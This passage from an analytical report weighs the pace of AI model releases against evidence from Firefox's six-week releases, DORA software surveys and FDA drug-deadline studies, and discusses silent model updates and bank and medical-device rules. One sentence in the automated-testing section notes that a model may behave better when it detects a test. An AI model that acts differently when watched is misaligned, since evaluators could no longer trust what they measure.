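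A dated version is safer, but the supplier still controls the software that runs it. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) found that a pinned version of Gemini 3 Flash had changed between June and August. In June it reasoned before answering in 59% of the tests, and later it did so in all of them. Some, but not all, of its measured biases also changed. The paper concludes that pinning a model's weights does not guarantee that its behaviour will stay the same.

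Faults at the supplier can have a similar effect, even when customers change nothing. In August 2025, three bugs affected Claude Sonnet 4, and one of them misrouted up to 16% of requests, according to Anthropic's own account, which Chishti and colleagues cite.

There is also weaker evidence that a dated version of GPT-4o changed without announcement. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports opposite results from the same test in May and June 2026 and attributes the difference to a silent update. However, there were only eight runs each month, and OpenAI has not confirmed an update.

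The bank can protect itself by rerunning its fixed set of complaints every week, even when the supplier hasn't announced a change. The bank won't learn why the model changed, but it can switch to its fallback before the error affects many customers.

### Rules for banks and medical devices

Bank supervisors have long expected banks to validate the models they use, but their current guidance does not cover the invented bank's complaints system. In April 2026, American regulators replaced guidance from 2011. *Model Risk Management* (2026), published by the OCC, which regulates national banks, says the new guidance discusses validation, monitoring and products from outside suppliers, but excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are "novel and rapidly evolving".

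The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) is not enforceable, even for the models it covers, and says it will be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. A large bank therefore has more official advice on changing a conventional credit-scoring formula than on changing a hosted model, which may well change more often. The bank could sensibly apply the same principles to both, and ordinary consumer protection law applies whichever it uses. The regulators plan to ask banks for information about their use of generative AI.

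American law lets a medical device manufacturer submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test each one, and their benefits and risks. If the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again. The FDA finalised its guidance on such plans for AI devices in December 2024.

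This works well when a manufacturer retrains its own model on new scans and can say in advance how accurate the result must be. It is harder to use when the device depends on a hosted model, because the manufacturer would have to describe a replacement that its supplier may not have announced yet. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) suggests a partial answer for regulated software in general. The developer keeps a fixed set of important cases and past failures, reruns it after every change of model, prompt or source documents, and records why it accepted or reversed the change. A hospital that only buys the device depends on the manufacturer to do this.

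The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to give up-to-date documentation to companies that build AI systems on them. The documentation has to help those companies understand what the model can and cannot do, and it covers intended tasks, acceptable uses, input and output formats, technical requirements for integration, and information about the training data. It does not have to include a comparison with the previous version or a minimum notice period before a model is retired, which the bank would most need when a model changes.

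### Staying behind or upgrading

Many organisations may feel little of this pressure because they don't use the newest models. Maya Mikhailov, who runs Savvi AI, says in PYMNTS's *Experts Say Potential Frontier AI Slowdown Won’t Slow Adoption* that most business customers "aren't even using the state-of-the-art models to begin with". This is one executive's impression, and the survey finding that most organisations use AI doesn't show which versions they use or whether they test replacements. But OpenAI was still running 2024 versions of GPT-4o in autumn 2026, presumably because some customers had not moved on.

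Customers who stay on older models have fewer changes to manage, but each one is larger, and they go without improvements in the meantime. The Microsoft customers who moved from GPT-4o to GPT-5.1 skipped more than a year of releases in one step. As an example of the improvements a newer model can bring, GPT-5.5 Instant scored 38.4 out of 100 on a test of medical work for clinicians, compared with 32.9 for GPT-5.3 Instant. It was also the first Instant model to which OpenAI applied its stronger safeguards against biological and cyber misuse, though OpenAI added them because the model was more capable.

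A bank also has to deal with criminals who adopt new AI faster than it does. Ben Colman, whose company Reality Defender detects fakes, told PYMNTS that new AI abilities appear in fraud against bank call centres three to six months after their release. He has a commercial reason to stress the danger, but if he is right, a bank that keeps the same fraud detection model for a year will spend at least half that year facing attacks that use newer AI than its defences do.

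## What faster release did in software and drug approval

The effect of testing time is hard to isolate in frontier AI because nobody can release the same model twice, once after a week of testing and once after three months. Each developer releases only a few major models a year, and they differ in ability as well as testing time. Software companies and drug regulators have much longer records, and some of them changed pace at a known date while much else stayed the same. The Firefox browser crashed about as often after its developers moved from yearly to six-weekly releases. Drugs that American regulators approved just before a deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems later, but the regulators dispute that the deadline was the cause.

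### Firefox before and after March 2011

Mozilla used to release a major version of Firefox about once a year. In March 2011 it moved to a six-week schedule, partly to compete with Google's Chrome. Mozilla claimed that small, frequent releases also improve quality.

In *Do Faster Releases Improve Software Quality?*, Khomh, Dhaliwal and colleagues compared two major Firefox versions from the old, slower schedule with five from the new one, along with their minor updates, all released in 2010 and 2011. The same organisation wrote both sets with largely the same staff, so the comparison avoids many of the differences between companies. An earlier study had compared Firefox, then still on its slow schedule, with Chrome and found that Firefox fixed bugs sooner, though the difference was not statistically significant.

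Firefox automatically sends Mozilla a report when it crashes. Khomh and colleagues used these reports to measure how often each version crashed and how long it ran before crashing. They also counted the bugs linked to crashes and divided that number by the length of the release cycle, because a version in use for a year gets more reports than one in use for six weeks.

| Measure | Yearly releases | Six-week releases |
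|---|---|---|
| Bugs reported per day after release | no significant difference | no significant difference |
| Crashes per day | no significant difference | no significant difference |
| Running time before a crash | longer | shorter |
| Median time to fix a bug | 16 days | 6 days |
| Share of bugs fixed during testing | larger | smaller |
| Time until a new version produced half of all crash reports | 9 weeks (Firefox 4) | 4 weeks (Firefox 7) |

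The study covered so few versions that it could have missed a moderate difference in bugs or crashes. Khomh and colleagues did find that the newer versions crashed sooner after starting, but they could not tell whether this came from weaker testing or from one or two unlucky bugs.

The faster repairs are less impressive than they look. *Understanding the Impact of Rapid Releases on Software Quality* (Khomh, Adams and colleagues, 2015), a longer version of the study, found that developers were passing harder bugs on to later versions, which alone can shorten the median repair time. For example, if four of nine bugs take 6 days to fix and the other five take 16, the median is 16 days, but it falls to 6 if the team postpones the five harder bugs.

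*The Impact of Switching to a Rapid Release Cycle* (da Costa, McIntosh and colleagues, 2016) examined how long finished fixes in Firefox waited to be released. It used 72,114 issue reports, according to *Does the duration of rapid release cycles affect the bug handling activity?* (2021), and found that developers fixed issues faster on the new schedule but took longer to include the fixes in a release. Developers had prioritised the backlog under the old schedule but favoured recent fixes under the new one.

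Mozilla released a new version every six weeks, but each version spent at least 18 weeks in three test channels, so Mozilla was always testing three versions at once. About 100,000 people used the first channel, 1 million the second and 10 million the third, before more than 100 million received the finished version. Mozilla also ran thousands of automated tests on every change.

The larger audience at each stage made rare faults more likely to surface. If a fault affects one user in a million during each six-week stage, the chance that at least one user encounters it is about 10% in the first channel, 63% in the second and almost 100% in the third.

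The Firefox study is therefore evidence about release cadence, and it doesn't support short testing. The longest that outside testers have recently had with a frontier model is four weeks, far less than Firefox's 18. An AI developer could test several models at once, as Mozilla did with Firefox versions, but it would need more testers and its models would be older at release. At 15 index points a year, a model that spent 18 weeks in testing would be about five points behind the developer's best model at release (15 × 18/52).

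Some customers also disliked the faster schedule. Almost 20% of users stayed on old versions for a long time, and many of them were companies that did not have time to prepare for each release. Mozilla eventually gave companies a separate version that changed more slowly, much as AI suppliers let customers keep using a specific version of a model.

### Fast teams may simply be better teams

DORA, a research group at Google Cloud, has surveyed software teams for more than a decade. It distinguishes throughput from instability. Throughput is how quickly changes reach users and how quickly a team recovers from a bad change. Instability is how often a release needs an urgent repair or leads to unplanned work. *DORA 2025 faster but are we any better* (2025) recounts that DORA's early surveys found the best teams could release hundreds of times a day and still have lower failure rates than their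 peers. This contradicted many managers' assumption that faster work must be sloppier.

Gene Kim, who worked on DORA's first surveys, writes in the foreword to its *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) that reliability seemed to require smaller and much more frequent releases. He adds that teams needed automated tests, close monitoring of live software, and systems that let them change one part without coordinating with everyone else.

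Teams with all of these are probably better at their work in other ways too. This makes the survey results hard to interpret, because frequent releases can go with fewer failures even if releasing more often makes every team less reliable. The following invented figures for 200 teams show how:

| Type of team | Releases monthly | Releases daily |
|---|---|---|
| Able | 20 teams, 2% of releases fail | 80 teams, 3% fail |
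| Struggling | 80 teams, 15% fail | 20 teams, 25% fail |
| Average of all teams | 12.4% fail | 7.4% fail |

The teams that release daily look safer because most of them are skilled. But any team that moved from monthly to daily releases would have more failures, and a struggling team that copied the leaders would suffer the most.

Khomh and colleagues mention that Escrow.com had 70% fewer defects after it moved to two-week releases. The company had also reorganised its teams and introduced many other practices, so nobody can tell from a before-and-after comparison how much of the improvement came from the schedule.

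DORA's recent surveys cast more doubt on the idea that speed and stability go together. In 2024, teams that used more AI had lower throughput and less stable releases. In the 2025 survey of nearly 5,000 people, teams that used more AI had higher throughput, but their releases were still less stable. DORA's explanation is that teams have learned to work faster with AI but have not yet improved the systems that keep fast work under control. Nathen Harvey, who leads the research, told TechTarget (2025) that teams are always under pressure to move faster and that "stability kind of comes second".

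The selection problem affects these results too. Teams decide how much AI to use, and an unstable team might turn to AI because it is already struggling. DORA describes AI as an amplifier of a team's existing strengths and weaknesses. If that is right, the average effect is a poor predictor of the effect on any one team.

*The J-Curve Is Not a Waiting Game* (7ynk3r, 2026), a personal blog post, gives second-hand evidence about the size of the effect. It reports that in a later DORA model, the share of failed changes rises from 5% to 6% after a team adopts AI. This rise matters more when output also grows. A team that went from 100 changes a month to 130 would have 7.8 failures a month instead of 5, an increase of 56%.

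The post's other figures are harder to accept. It reports 242% more incidents per pull request (a proposed code change) and nearly 60% more incidents a month. If both figures came from the same teams, those teams would be making fewer than half as many pull requests as before (1.6/3.42), yet the post reports that they completed more work. The figures probably come from different groups of teams.

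### Drugs approved just before a deadline

In 1992, Congress allowed the FDA to charge drug companies fees, and in return the agency promised to decide on 90% of new drugs within 10 months, or within six months for priority drugs. The average review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*.

These deadlines let researchers study the effects of rushed reviews. *Drug Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) compared drugs that the FDA approved shortly before its deadline with drugs it approved at other times. The study checked which drugs the agency later withdrew for safety reasons or required to carry a "black box" warning, its most serious kind.

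The FDA found mistakes in their data. Daniel Carpenter admitted leaving out four or five black box warnings, but said that the agency's own records had missed many as well. He published his data and corrected the results, which KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives for drugs approved between 1993 and 2005:

| Version | Near-deadline drugs with a serious problem | Other drugs with a serious problem | Odds ratio calculated from the percentages |
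|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 14% | 3% | 5.3 |
| Corrected | 15% | 5% | 3.4 |

The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. The corrected odds ratio is therefore

(0.15/0.85) / (0.05/0.95) = 3.4

These ratios are simple comparisons that take no account of differences between the drugs.

The correction weakened the link but did not remove it. The corrected percentages represent about 13 of 88 near-deadline drugs and 11 of 226 others. With counts this small, a rough 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 1.5 to 8, and a few misclassified warnings can change the result considerably.

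The FDA's drug chief, Janet Woodcock, also rejected the idea that deadlines push the agency into approving unsafe drugs. She said it would not approve a drug that was not ready and could always refuse, according to CTV News' *FDA deadlines may impact drug safety*. The near-deadline approvals included the painkiller Vioxx, which came off the market in 2004 because it increased the risk of heart attacks and strokes. But difficult drugs are more likely to keep reviewers busy until the deadline and may also be more likely to cause problems later, so near-deadline drugs could have worse safety records even if nobody rushed.

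In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli made a similar objection to a 2012 follow-up paper by Carpenter and three other colleagues. They argued that the paper left out obvious differences between drugs and contained clear errors. When they corrected for both, the link between time pressure and safety problems was neither robust nor statistically significant. Nardinelli was an FDA economist, so he had a reason to defend the agency, and Carpenter had a reason to defend his findings.

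A separate group then studied 222 new drugs that the FDA approved between 2001 and 2010. Over a median of 11.7 years, the group counted 123 safety events, including 3 withdrawals, 61 boxed warnings and 59 official safety communications (Brennan, 2017, *Significant Safety Events Found in a Third of FDA-Approved Drugs, Study Finds*). *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (Downing, Shah and colleagues, 2017) reports that drugs approved close to the FDA's review deadline had 1.9 times the rate of safety events of other drugs (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 3.05). Drugs approved through the FDA's accelerated process, which accepts less direct evidence of benefit, had 2.2 times the rate.

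But drugs reviewed in less than 200 days had 0.46 times the rate of safety problems of other drugs, which suggests that short reviews are not dangerous in themselves. Perhaps the FDA finishes quickly when a drug is simple and its evidence is clear. Or the danger may come from having to finish a difficult review by a fixed date. Both explanations fit the data, and both suggest that review length is a poor measure of quality unless one also knows how hard the case was.

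### The December rush

Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, looked for rushed approvals unrelated to official deadlines. Regulators approve unusually many drugs in December, which accounts for 15% of approvals in the US and 21% in a group of other countries and the EU. An even spread would give about 8%. Cohen and colleagues think officials want to finish pending work before the new year.

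In the US and the EU, drugs approved in December had about 20% more reported adverse effects than comparable drugs. The gap was larger in years when regulators made a larger share of their approvals in December. Drugs that the FDA approved in the week before Thanksgiving also had more reported adverse effects, but drugs that European regulators approved that week did not. Since Thanksgiving is an American holiday, this supports the idea that the regulator's workload is the cause.

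Popular drugs attract more reports because more people take them, but controlling for the size of the American market did not change the results there. Drugs approved in December were also no more novel than others.

Cohen and colleagues also checked whether companies timed their riskiest applications for a busy December. This is unlikely, because American drugs whose reviews were due to end in December had no more adverse effects than others. But the same result also counts slightly against their own explanation that rushed reviews cause harm. Drugs due in December are presumably more likely to get a December decision, so they should have at least a few more adverse effects. The excess may have been too small to detect, because many reviews do not end when they are due.

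Cohen and colleagues estimate that, if rushing explains the whole excess, it causes roughly 1,400 deaths a year. They start from 77 December drugs a year and 1,200 reports for a typical drug, so a 20% increase is about 18,500 extra reports. They then apply the share of American reports that involve deaths, 7.6%. Under other assumptions, their estimate rises to 9,000 deaths. They acknowledge that they could not measure the benefits of earlier approval, which might outweigh these deaths if regulators are generally too cautious.

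One proposed remedy is for regulators to put drugs approved in a busy period into a "holding tank" and review them again before they go on sale. This would be easy to try with AI. If a developer rushed to finish its tests before a conference or a rival's launch, a second team could review the evidence after the launch date but before the developer widened access.

These drug studies all concern the last stage of a long process. Before the FDA sees an application, human trials have typically lasted five to ten years, and about 90% of the drugs that enter them are never approved. The FDA also earns nothing from a drug's sales. A frontier AI developer has only weeks or months of evidence and profits from the launch, so a rushed decision by a developer could do more damage than one by a drug regulator.

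### When fast release was safe

Frequent releases reduce harm only if a team can undo most of its mistakes. Suppose one software team releases once a year, with a 30% chance of a serious fault that takes 10 days to repair. Another team releases 50 times a year, with a 5% chance of a serious fault each time, and can go back to the old version in an hour.

| | One release a year | 50 releases a year |
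|---|---|---|
| Expected faulty releases per year | 0.3 | 2.5 |
| Expected time with a fault in use per year | 3 days | 2.5 hours |

The fast team is much safer than the slower one if a fault does harm only while it is in use, but it causes about eight times as much damage if every faulty release does lasting harm immediately.

A hosted AI model is easier to withdraw than a browser. OpenAI restored the old GPT-4o in about a day, whereas it took weeks for most Firefox users to install a new version. Open-weight models are the hardest to withdraw. Vioxx was easier to recall because pharmacies could stop selling it. People who misuse an open model also have good reason to keep the old version, whereas Firefox users generally want the repaired one.

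The size of each change also matters. Mozilla could switch off an unfinished feature and leave it for the next version, and DORA's best teams could change one part of their software without touching the rest. A model's abilities all depend on the same weights, so training that makes it better at programming can also change how it responds to requests for medical advice. A smaller release can still change one ability a lot, as the jump in hacking ability between two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview showed.

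Automated tests worked well for Firefox partly because a crash is easy to recognise. They also work well for some AI faults, such as an answer in the wrong format or a known jailbreak. They are much less useful for unfamiliar faults or for dangers that have to be measured in trials with novices. A model, unlike a browser, may also behave better when it detects a test.

Expanding a trial to a large public audience is good at finding rare faults, but an AI developer cannot rely on it to find a model's most dangerous ones. If ten million people tried a model with dangerous abilities, some would want to misuse those abilities, whereas the same number trying a browser would be unlikely to endanger anyone else.

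The fields differ most in how much harm a single fault can do. When a browser crashes, the user usually loses a few minutes of work, although a security flaw can do much more damage. A bad drug can kill its users, and the harm may take years to become clear. Most faults in AI models are closer in severity to a browser crash, but helping someone develop a pathogen or carry out a major cyberattack is closer to a bad drug.

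A developer that hosts its model can update the tone and formatting every few weeks while blocking risky biology questions until a slower trial with novices is finished. The trial has to finish before an open-weight release, because anyone who downloads the model can run it without the developer's filters.
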